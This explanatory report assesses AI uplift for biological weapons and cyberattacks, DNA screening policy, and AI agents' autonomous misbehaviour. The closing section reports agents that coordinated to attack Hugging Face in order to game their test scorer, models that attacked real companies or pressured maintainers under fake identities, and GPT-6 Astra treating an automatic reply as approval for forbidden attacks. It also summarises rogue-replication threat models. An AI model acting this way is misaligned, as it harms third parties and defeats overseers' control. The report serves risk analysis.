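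These figures are probably too extreme. A chance can't go above 100%, so someone who already succeeds at a step 80% of the time can't become 1.4 times as successful at it. The steps also aren't independent, because a careful, patient person tends to do well at all of them. The top and bottom figures also depend on the true effect being at the same end of the interval for every step, but AI is more likely to help a lot with some steps and hardly at all with others.

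The trial does not support the idea that small gains multiply across tasks. If a gain of 1.4 times compounded over the three core tasks, people with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues' model instead estimates that they were 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This comparison is rough, because the figure of 1.4 describes a typical task and not these three in particular.

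A real project would also include steps that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying their own work from start to finish. An attacker who can't get an essential material will fail, however good the advice on everything else. The trial therefore can't show how much AI changes the odds of completing a weapon, even for beginners using 2025 models.

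### Are skill and materials still the bottleneck?

Sceptics can reasonably cite the trial as support for an old view in biosecurity, that a lack of hands-on skill and materials holds attackers back more than a lack of information. The models in the trial had extensive biological knowledge, yet only 5% of the people using them finished. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, Matt Field likewise found in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that anyone hoping to develop a weapon with AI still faces many obstacles. One expert told him that without intervention the situation would probably be much riskier within a year.

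Scores on written tests looked more alarming than the trial's results. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. By the time of the trial, leading models already outscored experts on this kind of test, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on it. Developers still use it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts got only 21.1% right on the 107 questions that don't require images. A model can therefore beat the experts and still be wrong most of the time. A beginner may waste weeks on wrong answers that a virologist could throw out.

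The sceptics' argument has two gaps. First, companies have released much better models since the summer of 2025, and people have had another year to learn to use them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so a more practised group might have got more out of the same models. Second, the argument is weakest for experts, who already have the skill and often the materials. They may lack time or knowledge of a neighbouring field, and a model can save them time and provide that knowledge.

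Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, cutting the cost of ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and they would presumably have noticed if someone had asked for a dangerous virus.

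### What the AI companies say about their own models

Anthropic divides the danger into two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to the notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

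Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Treating a model as CB-1 is a decision about safeguards and does not prove that beginners can build weapons with it. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help beginners do so, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). Hong and colleagues' trial included models from the Opus 4 series, and they made little visible difference. The caution still made sense because Anthropic had to decide before the trial was run.

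OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the label in biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

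In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These statements are compatible only because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. The earlier definition was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The newer one is about whether the model could stand in for the world's best specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, since a research assistant can save a team months of work but not replace its leading scientist. Mythos 5 might well have met the earlier definition.

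Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic also concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the company for relying on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are slow to repeat, which is a drawback when new models appear every few weeks. The biosecurity group SecureBio has seen the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, though, in what it calls the first external review of this kind.

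Anthropic has also reported five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could contribute to biological weapons, which it found and blocked between December 2025 and August 2026 (Canal 26, *Claude bajo la lupa*, 2026). Three concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. One was a grant application to study more harmful forms of the chikungunya virus at a military research institute.

Experts disagree about how sinister these cases are. In *Anthropic Park*, the virologist Wain-Hobson thinks the only reason to do the chikungunya research today is to threaten or cause harm. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. One project was looking for mutations that would make a virus less harmful to mice.

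Anthropic claims only that the scientists all tried to get around its restrictions, not that they meant to build weapons. People evade regional blocks for many reasons, so the cases are better evidence of who uses AI for risky biology than of what they intend. The scientists were trained researchers, a group that Hong and colleagues did not test. In a bird flu case, Anthropic described Claude's contribution as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". But coming up with a study and designing it is hardly clerical work, and a model that did it well would be very useful to an expert.

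### Safeguards in the model

AI companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that block them, and ban users who persist. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put stronger limits on its latest models for biological research that could also be used to make weapons. These measures probably stop most beginners. They work less well against experts, because most of an expert's questions are ordinary science and the dangerous ones look similar. A filter strict enough to catch the bird flu researcher would also obstruct people working on vaccines. Banned users can also return. In Wain-Hobson's account of the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days.

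All of these measures depend on the company running the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can retrain it until it stops refusing, and they have no reason to install the classifiers. The company can't ban them, and usually won't know what they are doing.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. This is the only one of these safeguards that still works after a model's weights are released, because users can't unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. But a user could train the model further on the missing papers or paste them into a prompt, which is easier for an expert, who knows which papers matter. A very capable model might also work out some of what is missing from general biology, and the filter would have to leave in whatever legitimate virologists need. Filtering is therefore most useful against beginners with open-weight models,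 since refusals and bans can't stop them.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, which makes it the most useful safeguard specific to biology.

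American rules on DNA screening have been unstable. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of research funding, and in 2025 ordered a replacement. That replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

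From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

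The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal money. A private company or a lone attacker can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy is therefore poorly suited to stopping malicious beginners, who are unlikely to have federal grants.

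*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further gaps that three biosecurity experts pointed out in comments to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks that some of its key terms, including the minimum length, are too loose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that a pathogen can be altered without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do everything the policy requires of it in so short a time.

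Congress could close the largest gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier, whoever the customer is. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for it, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers' support is more significant than the AI companies' because the manufacturers would have to follow the rule themselves.

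Europe is further behind, and national rules in the EU differ or do not exist. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep selling to American customers. A law covering the whole American market would spread this way more effectively than one tied to federal grants.

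Some gaps would remain even if efforts to expand screening succeeded. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which had a representative on the advisory board of Hong and colleagues' trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the funder's staff also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nearly a fifth of suppliers could then still sell to anyone. The staff therefore want to prevent attackers from knowing which suppliers those are, so that any order risks a report to the police.

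AI may also make screening harder. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers found that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past screening software, though they did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, the screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. The makers of screening software will have to keep issuing fixes as the design tools improve.

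### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requires them to prohibit such weapons on their territory. It applies however the maker got the knowledge, so it covers weapons made with any kind of AI, including open-weight models. But it has no inspectors. In 1979, four years after it came into force, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but later investigations traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a military weapons programme that the Soviet Union had kept running despite belonging to the treaty.

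A government with a secret programme already has the scientists, laboratories and materials that a beginner lacks. It can make its own DNA, so screening by commercial suppliers would not affect it. Refusals would not stop it either if it had its own AI model or an open-weight one. The remaining protection against such a government, or anyone else who gets past these safeguards, is to limit the damage. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

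## How much damage could permitted AI do in cyberattacks?

Permitted AI already helps attackers break into organisations quickly and cheaply, but the known damage is stolen data and disrupted services. There is no public evidence that it has caused mass deaths, or that it could shut down a country's power grid for weeks. The best models can now take over a well-protected test network without human help, though nobody was defending it. The Statement on Superintelligence would leave these models legal.

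### How AI changes an attack

An attacker must first find a flaw that lets them into a network, and then usually take many more steps to reach anything valuable. Both normally require skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. An AI model can search for flaws much more cheaply, carry out many of the later steps itself, and change its plan when a step fails. An attacker can also run many copies of the model to attack hundreds of organisations at once.

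Low cost can matter more than skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human team spends $20,000 on each attack and succeeds against one target in four. Each success costs $80,000, so a small firm that would pay a $50,000 ransom isn't worth attacking. A model that costs $200 per attack and succeeds against one target in fifty costs $10,000 per success. The model is much less skilled than the human team, but it makes the small firm profitable to attack.

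*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which included exploring networks, finding flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

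Some security researchers doubted that this was as big a step as Anthropic suggested. The company published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account or look for the same attackers. The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Claude also made things up, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

The critics had a point about the 80 to 90% figure. Hackers have used automated tools for decades, and anyone who runs a conventional scanning program also leaves most of the work to software. Claude's ability to choose many of its own next steps was new, but the campaign's few successes don't show how much that ability added.

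### Simulated networks

Tests on simulated networks provide firmer evidence, because the testers know what the model did on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

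By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that large improvements do not always require a new model. Models' hacking skills could therefore keep improving under a treaty that banned new models but let companies keep training existing ones.

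AISI also estimates the longest task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI can't say by how much with any confidence, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

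Even a success rate of 3 in 10 can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. At a success rate of 6 in 10, it is about 99%.

But ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to nearly 100%. The attempts also may not be independent, because a model that lacks a skill the network requires could fail every time.

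The lack of defenders is a bigger obstacle to applying these figures to real companies. In The Last Ones, nobody watched for intruders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt had no consequences. A real security team might notice the attempt and shut the attacker out.

Suppose defenders stop half of all attempts before they finish and then close the way in for good. Each attempt now has a 15% chance of success (0.5 × 0.3) and a 35% chance of failing unnoticed, which lets the attacker try again (0.5 × 0.7). The chance of success within five attempts is

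0.15 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.23.

Defenders have cut the attacker's chance of breaking in from 83% to 23%, and further attempts on the same network would barely raise it. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach could attack 100 similar networks and expect to break into about 23.

### A harder test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from tests on a much more secure network called Zero Energy. The goal was to gain control of the part of the network that holds a fictional company's research, and no route to it had been deliberately planted, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

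GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to finish the network in 2026, and that NCSC experts had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal.

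The test still made things easier for the models than a real attack would. OpenAI's safeguards and some of Windows' protections were off. Automated security software was running, but no staff were there to respond to it. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended, though without passwords. The test therefore shows much more about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get in.

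AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The models may well be more capable than the test showed but still succeed less often against a company with a good security team.

Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results from a simulated network do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

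Tests on real software and hardware suggest that AI models still can't successfully attack the hardest targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39% of the company's Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

### What "Critical" means

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, as Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general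 goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and in September it designated the model Critical. Zero Energy, which AISI reported three months later, supports that decision, since the models were given a goal and worked out how to achieve it. But OpenAI's definition does not specify how much harm an attack must do. A model that could steal research from any company but could never cause a blackout might still be Critical.

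### Attacks in 2026

Criminals have done a lot of damage with cheaper models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, describes a free program that lets an AI model run most of an intrusion after a person sets the goal. Attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, among others. Some attackers gained high-level access in less than three hours. The FBI says the program lets people with little expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

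In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports the security company CrowdStrike's claim that a Chinese group used the program to break into about 140 targets in 11 days. If that is right, the group broke into far more targets than the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case tried to.

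The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that these attacks used known weaknesses and that AI gave the attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Outsiders often can't tell how much AI contributed to a cyberattack. In late November, an attack forced Britain's welfare department to take online services down, though pensions and benefits were still paid. The prime minister called the attack AI-enabled but didn't explain what the AI had done (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Earlier that month, a series of failures had disrupted American banks, air traffic and Microsoft's office software. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence that the ARTEX program was responsible.

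### What would make an attack a catastrophe?

To cause mass death or the collapse of a state, an attack would have to disable something people cannot live without, over a wide area, for longer than they can cope. Electricity is the most obvious candidate because water pumps, hospitals, telephones and fuel stations depend on it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. A blackout would probably have to last weeks to kill large numbers of people, so the attackers would need to destroy equipment that is slow to replace or keep undoing the repairs.

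AI could make it easier to attack a national grid. A grid has many operators with different equipment, and a human team would have to study each of them, while copies of a model could study them all at once. But the attackers would still have to succeed in many places at nearly the same time, against engineers who would disconnect their systems as soon as they understood what was happening.

Cyberattacks on hospitals already contribute to deaths. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computer systems of a company that does blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Similar attacks on hundreds of hospitals during a pandemic could kill many more people, and would take no more skill than the London attack.

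A financial catastrophe seems harder to bring about. Even a very large theft from a bank would leave most people's savings intact, and governments can close markets and guarantee deposits while banks restore their records from backups. The danger would be much greater if attackers had secretly corrupted the backups too, because banks would have no reliable record of who owned what.

A cyberattack on military command systems could be the most direct way to cause mass death. A nuclear-armed government that lost contact with its forces or received a false warning of an attack might start a war by mistake, even if the cyberattack destroyed nothing. The most important command systems are secret and largely separate from the internet, so public tests of AI models reveal very little about how vulnerable those systems are.

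The evidence does not show that AI could cause any of these outcomes. Cooling Tower is the most relevant public test, but it simulates only one industrial system, without active defenders. NCSC thinks it highly likely that ransomware using AI will hit critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, but an attack on a single water company would fulfil that forecast. NCSC also counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, and the country coped with all of them.

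Much depends on whether a lack of skill is what prevents such attacks today. Russia and China probably already have the skill to attack power grids, but fear of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to. Criminals mostly want payment, so they would gain little from collapsing an economy. AI would make the biggest difference to groups that want to cause destruction but can't, such as terrorist organisations. The two campaigns the FBI highlights in its ARTEX alert involved stealing information and gaining access to other companies' systems, not destroying them.

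### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models, and software makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before release. Once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against anyone who has installed the fix. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders who search enough should eventually find and fix most of them, unless programmers using AI add new ones just as quickly.

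Hospitals and power companies will get these benefits later than software makers because they have to test and install each fix. Meanwhile, the published fix helps attackers identify the flaw. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours, not days. That is difficult for a hospital that cannot restart its equipment while patients are using it.

Some systems are so old that nobody can fix them. According to ITPro, the energy industry still has many that were never meant to be connected to the internet. Better models for finding flaws would not have helped most of this autumn's British victims much either, because the attackers used weaknesses that security experts already knew about. In the next few years, AI will probably help well-run technology companies more than their attackers, but it will probably help attackers more than badly maintained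 hospitals and water companies.

### Limiting access to the best models

AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (ARY News) describes as a testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI developers. The head start helps only if the defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find and the companies that use their software install the fixes.

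After a wider release, developers rely partly on the model's refusals. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but attackers can use other people's accounts. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found criminals who stole access keys for AI models and used the models to look for more keys.

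The United States also placed an export-control restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026. Export controls limit who abroad can receive a technology, so they might temporarily keep a model from a foreign intelligence service. They don't stop attackers inside the United States, and they can prevent hospitals and banks in friendly countries from using a model to find flaws in their own systems. They would also have made little difference to ARTEX's users, because the FBI found that these attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash series, which is cheap and has few visible safeguards.

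### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models limit how long any of these controls can work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones match the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On short tasks, the strongest open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

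If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach the skill shown in Zero Energy during 2027. But AISI says its measurements cannot predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jump that began with Mythos Preview.

Restricting a closed model therefore probably gives defenders several months to prepare, and the restriction has to be repeated for each new generation of models. After those months, attackers can get similar capabilities without the restrictions, perhaps at a lower price. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but AISI estimates the price at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

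ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw software after release. Its developer removed the original in October 2026, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thinks the number of installations is much higher. The emergency power in ControlAI's draft bill would face the same problem.

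Criminal law has a similar problem. Breaking into computers is already illegal in Britain and America, with or without AI, but police can rarely arrest someone whom another government protects. They can do more to warn victims. The FBI has started a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against AI-driven intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). ARTEX attacks produce a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders can detect them if they react quickly enough (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*).

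Patching and basic security measures work against every attacker, including one using a stolen account or an open-weight model. Many organisations neglect these measures because they cost money now, while customers, patients or suppliers may suffer much of the harm from a later attack. Legal requirements can correct that, and the UK government plans to strengthen its own through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

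## Could AI agents below superintelligence cause a catastrophe on their own?

Today's AI agents probably could not cause a catastrophe without human help, but agents below superintelligence have already taken some of the early steps towards one. In 2026, they broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack, hundreds of them cooperated, and they continued for days before anyone stopped them. There is no public evidence yet that an agent has permanently escaped its developer's control, earned enough money to cover its own costs, or replicated on its own. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow every model involved in the 2026 incidents.

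### What an agent would have to do

A misaligned agent would have to complete several steps to cause a catastrophe by itself. It would have to act outside its instructions, gain access to other computers, and keep running when people tried to stop it. To do more than local damage, it would probably also need money, computing power and more copies of itself. It would then have to cause mass deaths or bring down a state before anyone stopped it.

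METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) gave the first full account of how AI agents could escape human control and multiply. They might escape because someone steals a model or because the model copies itself to another computer. They would then earn money, buy or rent processors, and use them to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for email scams against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

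GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost about $11 an hour, or about $96,000 for a year of continuous use. At that price, rogue agents with $200 million a year could keep about 2,100 copies running, compared with the roughly 30,000 agents Anthropic had at work in August 2026. The rogue agents might run several times as many copies on their own hardware or with a cheaper model, but they would start out with far less computing power than the AI companies have.

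METR thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still gave low priority to a test threshold specific to this threat and concentrated on general skills, such as adapting to new circumstances. This was sensible, because an agent must be able to handle unexpected obstacles to run a criminal business.

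An agent could skip steps such as breaking in, earning money and copying itself if people had already given it the access it needed. An agent that maintains a power company's software, for example, would only need a reason to misuse its access. An agent that helps build its successors could also tamper with them. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* argues that the danger from sabotage begins with systems of roughly human level, well before superintelligence.

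### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three investigators to OpenAI afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

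The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Stealing the answers seems to have been a weaker motive. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's efforts to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours took part.

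The agents were also fairly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

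The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They gained enough control to change the company's private source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

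### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. So at first the models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

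The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued its attack. Mythos 5 first judged that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it wasn't, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it determined that its target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

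AISI had its own incident that month, during hacking tests it ran with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions online, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent used several invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

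AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

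The simulation may not show how Astra would behave in the real world, because the model may have noticed that its surroundings were fake. It might have been bolder if it believed nobody could get hurt, or more careful if it suspected a test. But AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often reasoned about which targets were allowed and attacked forbidden ones anyway.

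OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its tests of web browsing and professional computer use, where Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results could be right, because a newer model can behave better in ordinary work but worse in the situations where it could do the most damage. AISI used very hard hacking challenges and modelled its test on earlier incidents.

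More cases emerged in the autumn. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal in June and read non-public files, according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations by late September that its models might have affected them, and that Google and Meta have also acknowledged incidents.

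On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

### Badly run tests or badly behaved agents?

One explanation for these incidents is that the companies ran their tests badly. They switched off safety filters, left internet connections open and set impossible tasks. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Willison says AISI accidentally attacked other organisations with models whose filters were off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the solution is likely "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology.

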